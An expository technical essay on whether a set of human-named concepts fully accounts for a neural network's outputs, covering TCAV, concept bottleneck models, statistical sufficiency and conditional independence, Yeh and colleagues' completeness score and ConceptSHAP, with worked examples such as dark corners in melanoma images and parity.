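# Measuring whether a set of concepts fully accounts for a model's behavior

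## Concepts, activations and the question of completeness

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does using a short list of properties that people already have words for, such as stripes on an animal or bone spurs in a knee. The list is complete if the network's output depends only on how strongly each listed property is present. Most methods in this field produce such a list, but producing one does not show that it is complete.

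Suppose a network labels a photograph of a mole as melanoma, and an explanation attributes the decision to three concepts that dermatologists use: irregular pigmentation, irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels. A dermatologist finds all three in the photograph and agrees. But the network may also have relied on dark corners, the black surround that a circular camera aperture leaves. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined a large public collection of skin photographs and found dark corners far more often in the melanoma images than in the benign ones. A network trained on that collection tends to answer "melanoma" when the corners are dark. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a network could rank a melanoma above a benign lesion about 73% of the time (guessing gives 50%) with the lesions completely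 covered. So all three clinical concepts could be present and influence the network, while the explanation still left out something that affects the answer.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes how understandable an explanation is from how complete it is. It points out that printing every parameter and operation in a model always gives a complete explanation of a kind. For ResNet, a common image classifier, that printout would contain roughly 50 million learned parameters and ten billion arithmetic operations per image, which is too much for anyone to read. A list of ten or fifty concepts is short enough to read, so the question is whether it can also be complete, or how close it comes.

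### Splitting the model

To make the question precise, cut the network at one layer. Everything before the cut turns the input X into a vector of internal values, the activation A. Everything after the cut is the head, written g, which turns the activation into the output F:

X → A → F = g(A)

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) shows that most concept methods fit this scheme. The activation A can be large. In VGG-16, an older image network, one possible cut gives A 512 values at each position of a 7-by-7 grid, or 25,088 coordinates in total.

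Cutting the model at a chosen layer means the head receives only the activation A, so two photographs with the same activation get the same output, however different they look. If a connection bypasses that layer, A must also include the values it carries. The question of completeness is then whether a few numbers computed from A can replace A in determining the output.

### Concept vectors and concept scores

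The usual way to get such numbers is to represent each concept as a direction. A concept vector v has as many coordinates as the activation, and the concept score is the inner product of the two:

S = ⟨v, A⟩ = v₁A₁ + v₂A₂ + … + v_dA_d

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and A = (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A high score means the activation lies far along the concept's direction. With several concepts, S stands for all their scores.

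The standard method for finding a concept's direction from labeled examples is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a vector for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped examples. This need not take much data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found "arms" to be more important than the other concepts they tried.

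The second half of TCAV measures influence on a class, say "zebra". For each zebra photograph one computes how fast the zebra output rises when the activation moves a tiny step along v:

D = lim (ε→0) [g_zebra(A + εv) − g_zebra(A)] / ε = ∇g_zebra(A) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which D is positive. It applies to a concept and a class, not to a single input like the concept score above. A score near 1 means the concept pushes the model toward "zebra", a score near 0 means it pushes the model away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the concept's vector against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test rejects an average TCAV score of 0.5.

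The repetition matters because an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score can stay noisy even when N is large, because D may be near zero for some inputs and change sign from run to run.

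There is decent evidence that TCAV detects a concept's influence. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability printed on them, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. For the cab and cucumber classes, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. But the experimenters had built in both candidate cues, the image and the caption, whereas the dermatologist does not know the candidate cues in advance.

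### Models that must predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for concepts because it is built to compute concept scores first and then predict from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a model whose prediction "relies on the input x entirely through the bottleneck". Builders resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit toward the human annotation for its concept.

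Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color. They trained the models in three ways. An independent model learns to predict the answer from human-annotated concepts. A sequential model learns to predict it from the concepts the network itself predicted. A joint model learns to predict the concepts and the answer at the same time, with a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors. On the knees, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, with an error rate of 19.9% compared with 17.5%. The independent model's error rate was 24.0%.

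The main drawback is the need to annotate concepts. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists this and lost accuracy as the two standing difficulties. Newer variants use pretrained models to label the concepts automatically. According to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), these variants still predict less well than standard image models, and the automatic labels can be unreliable.

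At the bottleneck of a bottleneck model, the concept scores are the activation, so completeness holds by construction. This guarantee covers only the numbers that the network computes, which may differ from what a radiologist means by "bone spur". When Koh and colleagues gave concept errors very little weight in a jointly trained knee model, replacing its scores with the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. The guarantee does not extend to an ordinary network trained for the same task. It also no longer holds if the builders add a side channel from the input straight to the answer, an option that Koh and colleagues discuss for cases where the concept set is incomplete.

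### Why important concepts may not be enough

For an ordinary network, then, the analyst has a list of concepts with high TCAV scores. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that even ten such concepts may be far from enough to understand the predictions. TCAV tests only whether each concept, taken alone, is related to the output. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, an analyst may find several mildly related concepts and still miss the critical one.

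In their deliberately extreme example, the input is m fair coin flips and the output is 1 when the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can predict the output no better than by guessing. If each flip is a concept, a list missing just one concept doesn't help predict the output, so a list that contains nearly every concept isn't necessarily nearly complete.

TCAV can also miss a concept that clearly affects the output, because it measures only slopes. For example, the output may rise as a concept's score moves away from its midpoint in either direction. If scores fall evenly on both sides, D is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half. The TCAV score is then 0.5, and the significance test rejects the concept.

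Besides omitting concepts that a network uses, a list of important concepts can include one that it does not use. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a set of synthetic images in which only triangles could be red. They trained a network to recognize striped triangles, a task for which color is irrelevant. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles in 5,000 test images, whatever their color, so it very probably did not use redness. Yet "red" got a high TCAV score, because its vector partly lined up with the vector for "triangle".

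### Conditional independence

What the dermatologist wants to know is whether anything else matters *given* the three concepts. Probability theory has an exact notion for this. Two quantities U and V are conditionally independent given a third, W, if V carries no further information about U once W is known. In symbols:

U ⊥ V | W means P(U = u | V = v, W = w) = P(U = u | W = w)

for all values u, v and w that can occur together. (For continuous quantities, the same equation holds between distributions.)

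Suppose a school has equal numbers of eight-year-olds and eleven-year-olds. Suppose also that 10% of the younger children and 90% of the older ones are taller than 135 cm, and that 20% of the younger and 80% of the older know a certain difficult word, with the same percentages for tall and short children in each age group. Across the whole school, height predicts vocabulary: 74% of the tall children know the word, but only 26% of the others do. Within an age group, height does not predict vocabulary. Vocabulary and height are therefore dependent, but conditionally independent given age.

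Conditioning can also create dependence. In the simplest version of the coin-flip example above, we toss two fair coins and try to predict whether they match. Knowing only the second coin doesn't help, but if we already know the first, the second determines the answer. Checking each leftover property against the output separately therefore cannot establish completeness. We have to test whether everything left over, taken together, helps predict the output once the concept scores are known. If it doesn't, the concept scores are sufficient in the statistical sense.

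### Four choices behind every claim

The claim "these concepts are complete" has a definite meaning only for a specified layer, response, class of concepts and input distribution.

The choice of layer matters because each concept vector belongs to a single layer. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on their synthetic images, linear classifiers could identify an object's shape with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. Yet the TCAV scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. Such contradictions seem uncommon. In an ImageNet classifier, the layers split evenly on the direction of influence for 2.1% of the scores and disagreed considerably for 14%. Yeh and colleagues start at the layer nearest the output and work backward until the user is satisfied, which is sensible but makes the choice of layer subjective.

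The response is the aspect of the model's behavior to be explained. Dark corners might raise the probability of melanoma from 0.6 to 0.9 without ever changing the top answer. A list of concepts that omits them could then be complete for the top answer but incomplete for the probability. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues counts how often one can recover the *true* label from the concept scores, whereas Kůr and colleagues ask how well one can recover the model's own output. These targets differ wherever the model errs, so concepts that predict the disease well may fail to reproduce the model's mistakes, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

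The definition of a concept has to be restricted. If any function of the activation qualifies, the model's output is a concept, and a list containing only that output is complete but useless. Requiring each concept to be an inner product of the activation with a fixed vector helps, but only if the length of the list is also limited, because as many independent directions as A has coordinates will determine A exactly, even if no one can name them. Concepts could also be defined as curved regions of the activation space or as features that take several numbers to describe, and whether a list is complete can depend on which definition is used.

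Finally, completeness depends on the input distribution. If every photograph with dark corners at one clinic also shows a ruler, and no other photograph does, a list of concepts that includes "ruler" loses nothing by omitting "dark corners". For the same network at a clinic without rulers, that list is incomplete. Networks do exploit such coincidences. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reshuffled the pairings for testing. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Extending a completeness result from one dataset to other inputs therefore requires a further assumption.

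### A worked example

A small artificial model makes all this easy to calculate with. Its activation has three coordinates, A = (A₁, A₂, A₃), which are independent standard normal variables: each follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and none carries information about the others. The head computes

F = A₁ + A₂²/2

and the only named concept is A₁. Its concept vector is v = (1, 0, 0), so S = A₁.

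This example makes the four choices explicit: the layer is the one with these three coordinates, the response is the number F itself, concepts are inner products with fixed vectors, and inputs follow the normal distribution just described. The activations (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) both have a concept score of 1, but their outputs are 1 and 3. Changing (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 5) leaves the output at 3. The concept score leaves both A₂ and A₃ undetermined, but only A₂ affects the output.

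## Sufficiency of concept scores

In the worked example, the score A₁ summarizes the activation but omits information that the output depends on. Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient when it omits nothing relevant, and their definition applies to activations with little change.

### Fisher's sufficient statistic

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". A few numbers replace a mass of numbers too large to take in, and ideally they contain all the relevant information. A statistic is anything computed from the data. The data come from a probability distribution with an unknown parameter θ, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, and information is relevant if it helps to estimate θ. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if "no other statistic which can be calculated from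 the same sample" adds any information about θ.

Fisher's own example is estimating the spread of normally distributed measurements from either their average absolute deviation or their average squared deviation. With unlimited data, both methods give the right answer, but using absolute deviations takes about 14% more observations to reach the same precision. This is because absolute deviations lose some of the sample's information about the spread, while squared deviations yield a sufficient statistic, which keeps all of it.

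A statistic T is usually called sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability θ is tossed three times, and T is the number of heads. Any particular sequence with t heads has probability θᵗ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵗ. The sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 0.125 if θ = 0.5, and 0.081 if θ = 0.9. In both cases, each sequence has probability 1/3 given that there were two heads. The same holds for any θ between 0 and 1, so the order of the tosses adds no information about θ once T is known, and T is sufficient. The first toss alone is not sufficient, because the distribution of the other two still depends on θ.

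The factorization theorem makes sufficiency easy to recognize. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data x splits into two factors,

P_θ(x) = c(x) · k(T(x), θ)

where c does not involve θ, and k involves the data only through T. For the coin, c(x) = 1 and k is the expression above.

The proof is short when the data can take only separate values. Suppose the probability splits this way. All the datasets with T = t share the factor k(t, θ), so it cancels when we condition on T = t:

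P_θ(x | T = t) = c(x) / Σ c(x′), summing over all x′ with T(x′) = t

This does not depend on θ, so T is sufficient. For the other direction, we can write any probability as P_θ(x) = P_θ(x | T = T(x)) · P_θ(T = T(x)). If T is sufficient, the first factor does not depend on θ, and the second depends on the data only through T.

Sufficiency always depends on the assumed distribution and on the question. If a coin-tossing machine tends to repeat its last result, the order of heads and tails becomes informative, so the number of heads is no longer sufficient. Fisher points out that a statistician may want only the standard deviation of a population and not its mean, which changes what information is relevant. Every completeness claim similarly depends on the choice of input distribution and response, among other choices.

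### From parameters to responses

To apply the idea to a model, put the activation A in place of the data and the response Y in place of the parameter. The concept scores S are sufficient for Y if

Y ⊥ A | S

Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007), which is about reducing the number of variables in a regression, gives this condition in three forms. In the notation used here they are:

- The activation has the same distribution given S and Y as given S alone.
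- The response has the same distribution given A as given S alone.
- Y and A are conditionally independent given S.

Substituting the parameter θ for Y in the first form gives back Fisher's definition. Bayes' rule shows why the first two forms agree when A and Y are both random. Because A determines S,

p(a | s, y) = p(a | s) · p(y | a) / p(y | s)

The left side equals p(a | s) exactly when p(y | a) = p(y | s).

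The first form is sometimes easier to picture. Suppose the skin network draws its answer at random from its output probabilities. If the scores for the three clinical concepts are sufficient, then among photographs with the same scores, dark corners are as common in those that get the answer "melanoma" as in the rest.

Unlike the statistician in Fisher's problem, who doesn't know θ, an analyst with access to the model can run the head on any activation A and observe the response. But the analyst usually doesn't know how A varies among inputs that share the same scores.

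Yeh and colleagues base their completeness score on this idea. They assume that the scores of a complete set of concepts are sufficient statistics for the model's output, but they do not test the conditional independence itself.

### Sampled answers

The condition for sufficiency depends on whether the response involves chance. A language model usually computes a probability for each possible answer and then samples one. If the random numbers used for sampling are independent of the input, then the sampled answer Y is independent of A given S exactly when the probability p_y(A) of each answer y is a function of S.

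To prove this, note that P(Y = y | A) = p_y(A) by construction, and that conditioning on S as well changes nothing, since A determines S. If Y ⊥ A | S, then

p_y(A) = P(Y = y | A, S) = P(Y = y | S)

and the right side depends only on S. Conversely, suppose p_y(A) = q_y(S) for some function q_y. Averaging over all activations with the same scores gives P(Y = y | S) = q_y(S), which is also P(Y = y | A, S). So A adds nothing once S is given. (Here and below, "a function of S" allows exceptions on a set of inputs with total probability zero.)

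Randomness in the answer therefore does not loosen the requirement. Suppose the model in the worked example answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The activations (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have the same concept score, but their outputs of 1 and 3 give "yes" probabilities of 73% and 95%. The score is still insufficient because these probabilities differ, even though the model may well answer "yes" in both cases on any single draw.

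Many systems have a temperature setting, τ, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. This step is reversible at any positive temperature, so scores that are sufficient at one positive temperature are sufficient at all of them. At zero temperature the model always gives its top answer. Scores that are sufficient for the probabilities are also sufficient for the top answer, but the reverse doesn't always hold. In the earlier case, dark corners moved the probability of melanoma from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the top answer.

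### Deterministic outputs

Now let the response be the output itself, F = g(A), with no sampling. Then F is independent of A given S exactly when the variance of F given S is zero, that is, when F is a function of S.

Suppose F ⊥ A | S. Anything independent of A is also independent of every function of A, and F is a function of A. So F is independent of itself given S. The covariance of two independent quantities is zero, and the covariance of F with itself is its variance:

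Var(F | S) = Cov(F, F | S) = 0

F therefore equals its average given S, which is a function of S. Conversely, if F = m(S), then F is constant given S, and a constant is independent of everything. The argument applies to each number separately when the output has several. When the output is a class label, the argument applies to the variable that is 1 if the model's output is a given class and 0 otherwise.

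For a deterministic model, conditional independence reduces to functional dependence, meaning that two inputs with the same scores must get the same output. In the worked example, Var(F | A₁) = Var(A₂²)/4 = 1/2, so A₁ alone is not sufficient. Adding A₂ reduces this variance to zero, and so does adding only A₂², because the output does not depend on the sign of A₂.

Sufficiency also depends on which response is being explained. Suppose the model in the worked example outputs only whether F is positive. When A₁ = 1, the answer is always "yes" because A₂²/2 cannot be negative. When A₁ = −1, the answer is "yes" only if A₂² exceeds 2, which happens for about 16% of activations with that score. So on inputs where A₁ is positive, this concept is sufficient for the yes-or-no answer, though it is never sufficient for the value of F.

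*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) has a measure that makes this concrete for classifiers. It concerns sets of input features, but one can use concept scores instead. Pick an input at random, then pick a second at random from those with the same scores. The measure is the probability that the model puts both in the same class:

E[ Σⱼ P(class j | S)² ]

It equals 1 only if the class is a function of S. In the yes-or-no example, the probability of agreement is 1 among activations with A₁ = 1 but about 0.73 among those with A₁ = −1. The paper proves that adding a feature never lowers the average.

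These definitions concern the whole distribution of inputs, and a finite dataset can satisfy them almost trivially. Concept scores have many decimal places, so 5,000 photographs might all have different scores. If they do, any output on those photographs is a function of that one score, whatever the concept means. Learning from a sample therefore requires comparing inputs whose scores are close but not equal, which depends on assumptions about how smoothly the output varies with the scores.

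### Why the independence must be conditional

A simpler check for sufficiency may be misleading. It tests whether the output is related to the remainder R, which is whatever in the activation the concept scores do not determine. Under this check, the concepts account for everything if R and the output are unrelated.

The coin-flip example of Yeh and colleagues shows why this fails. If the m flips are written as bits, the output F is their parity (XOR), which is 1 when their sum is odd. Whatever values any m − 1 of the bits take, changing the remaining bit changes F, so P(F = 1) remains 1/2. F is therefore independent of any m − 1 bits taken together.

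Suppose there are a hundred bits and the analyst has named only the first, leaving the other 99 as the remainder. Even a joint test of all 99, with unlimited data and a perfect statistical method, will find no relation to the output. The named bit alone is also unrelated to the output. But given the named bit, the remainder determines the output completely.

The agreement measure above, the probability that two inputs with the same scores get the same output, stays at 1/2 whether the analyst has named 1, 2, or 99 bits, and rises to 1 only when the analyst names the hundredth. A method that adds concepts one at a time and stops when the measure no longer rises would stop at the start.

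The simple check can also make a sufficient score look insufficient. Suppose a network uses only irregular pigmentation, and dark corners are more common in photographs of irregularly pigmented moles. Dark corners then predict the output even though the pigmentation score is sufficient, just as height predicted vocabulary in the school where only age mattered.

Conditional mutual information measures the right thing. It is the average drop in uncertainty about Y from learning R, for someone who already has S:

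I(Y; R | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, R)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when Y ⊥ R | S, meaning that the output Y is independent of the remainder R given the concept scores S. If an analyst has named all but one of the parity bits, the remainder on its own has zero mutual information with the output, but given the named bits it has 1 bit, which is the output's entire entropy.

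*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses this quantity for models that predict a label Y from human-annotated concepts C plus a residual R. It shows that, under assumptions about how one intervenes on concepts, maximizing I(Y; R | C) is the same training goal as predicting the label as well as possible after replacing every concept with its true value. This goal requires the concepts and residual *together* to be sufficient, so a large value is desirable when the concepts miss something. The concepts alone are sufficient only if the value is zero. The value cannot exceed I(Y; X | C), the information about the label that the whole input X adds to the concepts.

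A stronger condition guarantees sufficiency. If the remainder R is independent of the pair (S, Y), then Y ⊥ R | S. Several of the regression models in Cook's *Fisher Lecture* meet this condition, and Cook uses it to identify the leftover part of the data as irrelevant in Fisher's sense. The condition fails for parity with one bit left over, because the scores and the output together determine that bit. I don't expect it to hold often in a trained network, because the properties an analyst leaves out tend to occur together with the ones on the list.

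### Valid and complete explanations

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, take a different route and define completeness through what is independent of the explanation. For them an explanation G is a function of both the input and the model's answer. A text listing the features of broccoli visible in a picture would be one. They define two properties:

- G is valid if some function of G predicts the model's answer with a small expected error.
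- G is complete if no function of the input that is nearly independent of G predicts the model's answer well.

For a deterministic output, Wolf and colleagues would call a sufficient set of concept scores valid, with zero error. Because their explanations may use the model's answer, an explanation that only repeats the answer is also valid. Validity therefore has to be combined with some limit on what may count as an explanation, as in the case of the list that contains only the model's output.

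They prove that, for models with two possible answers, a valid explanation must be complete. The exact version is simple and holds for any number of answers. Suppose G determines the answer, so F = t(G), and let U be any function of the input that is independent of G. Then U is also independent of F, because F is a function of G. The best prediction of F from U is therefore no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

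Their general theorem allows for small errors and a little dependence, and gives a minimum error rate α for any prediction from U. The printed formula for α is too large. If the model gives one of its two answers 1% of the time, and the allowed errors shrink toward zero, the formula gives a minimum error of about 4%. But always guessing the common answer is wrong only 1% of the time, and that guess is independent of any explanation because it never changes. The last inequality in their proof gives the square of the printed value. With that correction the theorem holds, but the bound is loose. For two equally common answers, it guarantees an error of about 17%, whereas the exact argument gives 50%.

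The converse is false, so an explanation can be complete in this sense without being valid. Take three equally likely inputs and an explanation that only singles out the first:

| Input | Output F | Explanation G |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 |

Let U be any function of the input that is independent of G. When G = 1, the input must be x₁, so U equals U(x₁). Because U is independent of G, it must also equal U(x₁) when G = 0, so U(x₂) = U(x₃) = U(x₁). U is therefore constant and cannot predict the output better than always guessing 0, which is wrong a third of the time, so G is complete. But when G = 0, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so G is not valid. The best guess from G is also wrong a third of the time, so G does not reduce the error even though it is complete.

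The example works only if the input contains nothing else. Suppose each input also contains an irrelevant fair coin flip, such as a random speck in the corner of an image. Let U equal the output when G = 0 and the coin flip when G = 1. U is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of G, so it is independent of G, yet it matches the output five times out of six. G is therefore no longer complete. Real photographs contain plenty of such noise, so the two properties may differ this much less often in practice than in small examples. Still, because they can differ, validity is the safer requirement for a list of concepts.

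The definition handles parity correctly. Suppose the explanation consists of all but one of the m bits. The output is a function of the input that is independent of those m − 1 bits and trivially predicts the output perfectly, so the explanation is as incomplete as possible. The definition gets this right because it considers every function of the input, including those that combine bits inside and outside the explanation, and not only the omitted bits.

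### Two other uses of "complete"

In statistics, "complete" has an older technical meaning that is easy to confuse with sufficiency. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, introduced it to study estimates that are correct on average. A statistic T is complete if the only function of T that averages zero for every value of θ is zero itself:

E_θ[f(T)] = 0 for all θ implies f(T) = 0

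(again ignoring events of probability zero).

Statistical completeness is very different from containing all the information, as two tosses of a coin with probability θ of heads show. The results are X₁ and X₂, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The full record (X₁, X₂) is sufficient but not complete, because X₁ − X₂ averages zero for every θ without always being zero. The first toss alone is complete, because the average of f(X₁) is f(0)(1 − θ) + f(1)θ, which is zero for every θ only if f(0) = f(1) = 0. But it is not sufficient, because it discards half the sample. The number of heads is both complete and sufficient.

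A sufficient statistic loses no information about the unknown parameter θ, and completeness in this sense also rules out a kind of redundancy. Lehmann and Scheffé show that when a statistic is both sufficient and complete, an unbiased estimate based on it is the only such estimate and has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. They also show that the statistic is equivalent to the minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, whenever a minimal one exists. Researchers on neural networks mean something different by a complete set of concepts. They consider one fixed distribution of inputs, not a family indexed by θ.

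The other use of "complete" comes from explainability itself, where it often means that the contributions assigned to the parts of an explanation add up to the output. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, guarantee this for concepts at the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where only linear operations follow. Each concept is a set of directions in the activation space. They split the activation into one part for each concept, plus a part A^⊥ perpendicular to all the concepts. If w holds the classifier's weights for a class and b is a constant, then

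F = w · A¹ + w · A² + … + w · A^⊥ + b

The sum is exact because the leftover part counts as one more concept. It would be exact however few concepts the analyst had found.

Vielhaben and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a police van. The concepts seem to correspond to windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tires, and the leftover part covers mainly the background. They chose the number of concepts so that their own completeness score reached only 0.5. This score is the share of the squared length of w that lies within the named concepts. The contributions of the concepts and the leftover part still add up perfectly. In this photograph, only the leftover part counts against "police van", so anyone who looked only at the named concepts would miss all the evidence against the class.

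Kůr and colleagues therefore treat recovering the output from the concepts and having the contributions add up as separate properties, and neither implies the other. The police van is an example of contributions that add up without sufficient concepts. For an example of sufficient concepts whose contributions don't add up to the output, let F = A₁ · A₂ and name both coordinates as concepts. They are sufficient because F is a function of them. Insertion, one of the rules that Kůr and colleagues study, starts with every concept at zero and measures the effect of adding each one alone. Both effects are zero because the other factor is zero, so the contributions add up to zero. Occlusion, another rule, removes each concept in turn from the full set. Each removal reduces the output from F to zero, so the contributions add up to 2F.

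## Measuring the degree of completeness

A set of concepts is either sufficient or not, and a short list will almost never be fully sufficient for a large network. An analyst therefore needs to measure how close a list comes. The best-known measure is the completeness score, which is based on how accurately one can classify inputs from their concept scores alone.

### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues treat each input as a collection of parts, such as patches of a photograph or stretches of text, and each part has its own activation vector. They compute the score as follows:

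1. For each part, take the inner product of its activation with each concept vector, after scaling both to length 1.
2. Trim away any inner product below a threshold β. A low value means only that the part doesn't resemble the concept.
3. Rescale what is left so that each part's list of concept scores has length 1. The scores of all the parts together make up S.
4. Train a decoder d, which turns S back into a full activation.
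5. Feed that activation to the model's own head g, whose parameters stay frozen, and record the top answer.

The completeness score compares the accuracy of these answers with the accuracy of the original model:

η = (accuracy of g(d(S)) − r) / (accuracy of g(A) − r)

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and the definition uses the best possible decoder. A completeness of 0 means that predictions from the concept scores are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as predictions from the whole activation. In practice, Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units as the decoder. They keep the original head instead of training a new classifier on S, so that the result depends on the model being explained and only the decoder needs training.

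Two details of this procedure affect what a high score means. First, each part of the input has its own concept scores, so ten concepts give 490 numbers in VGG-16, which has 49 patches. Second, the rescaling in step 3 discards information. With a single concept, every score above the threshold becomes 1, however strong the concept is. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues define the score without the threshold or the rescaling, so the two published versions can give different values for the same concepts.

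### Experiments with shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that make the score high. Their training objective rewards correct answers from the decoded activations. It also rewards vectors that lie close to their most similar patches and far from each other, which should make the concepts easier to recognize.

The first test used artificial images with up to 15 shapes in random colors. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was 1 when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The method had to find five concepts. To check them, 20 graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, and eight students judged each method.

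With the new method, all eight users identified all five relevant shapes. Users identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which activations vary most, and 3.8 with the centers of clusters of activations. The averages were 3.0 and 2.8 for two versions of ACE, which clusters image segments and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. The study is small, but the differences between methods are large compared with the variation between users. The study is also more informative than the finding that the new concepts had the highest completeness scores, since Yeh and colleagues had trained them to score highly.

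PCA does poorly because a direction can vary a lot without affecting the output. In the worked example, A₃ could have a variance of 1,000 and still be irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximizes a squared-error version of their score under conditions they call extremely stringent, including that the head preserves all distances and that the model's outputs match the labels perfectly.

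The second test used Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a network with 90% accuracy. The search produced 70 concepts, and removing near-duplicates left 53. Grass was one concept that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The completeness score stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of training settings. Since random guessing is right 2% of the time, a score of 0.9 means an accuracy of 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.88, or about 81%.

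The third test used a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Each part was a stretch of ten words, and four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the accuracy from the concept scores was 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888. On the 12,500 test reviews, that is about 11,100 correct answers, compared with 11,250 for the full model.

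Two of the four concepts were negative, with frequent words such as "worst" and "awful", and two were mostly positive. To check that the concepts influenced the network, Yeh and colleagues appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review. The average prediction, originally 0.516, fell to 0.103 and 0.364 for the negative concepts and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the positive ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked whether random words might also have a large effect, and was satisfied with the reply. That explanation is also unlikely because the predictions shifted in opposite directions for the negative and positive concepts. But like a high TCAV score, the test shows only that the concepts influence the network.

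### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, measures how much each concept contributes to the completeness score. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the m concepts one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the score rises when concept i joins. The ConceptSHAP value of i is the average rise over all possible orders:

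sᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [η(T ∪ {i}) − η(T)]

The sum runs over all sets T of the other concepts. This is the only rule under which the values add up to the total score, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never changes the score gets zero, and averaging two scores averages the values.

Parity shows the advantage of considering every set. The score stays at 0 until the last bit is added, then jumps to 1. Each bit comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/m. But if the list omits one bit, every set and every concept scores 0, including the concepts that the model uses. The same NeurIPS reviews include the objection that parity is a pathological example, because a subset of the concepts usually gives partial information. The opposite problem, redundancy, is probably more common. If two concepts are copies of each other and either one is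 sufficient, each gets half the credit.

Fifty-three concepts can form about nine quadrillion sets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression. Their four values for the film reviews are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90 but should add up to 0.97. The estimation method may explain the gap, but a gap this large is a reason not to read much into small differences between concepts, such as the one between the first two.

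### Accuracy and agreement

A more basic problem is that the completeness score counts matches with the true labels, not with the model's own answers.

Suppose a model classifies 100 moles as benign or malignant and gets ten wrong. The answers decoded from the concept scores are wrong for a different ten. Both accuracies are 90%, so the completeness score is 1, even though the two sets of answers differ on 20 moles.

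Two predictors with accuracies a and b on a two-class task agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. For the film reviews, with accuracies of 90% and 88.8%, agreement could be anywhere from 78.8% to 98.8%. The four concepts may therefore fail to reproduce between 150 and 2,650 of the model's 12,500 answers, and the score of 0.97 does not determine where in that range the number falls.

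The score can exceed 1. If a concept predicts the true label perfectly and the model is right 90% of the time, the score is (1 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25, but the decoded answers still differ from the model's on the 10% of inputs where the model is wrong.

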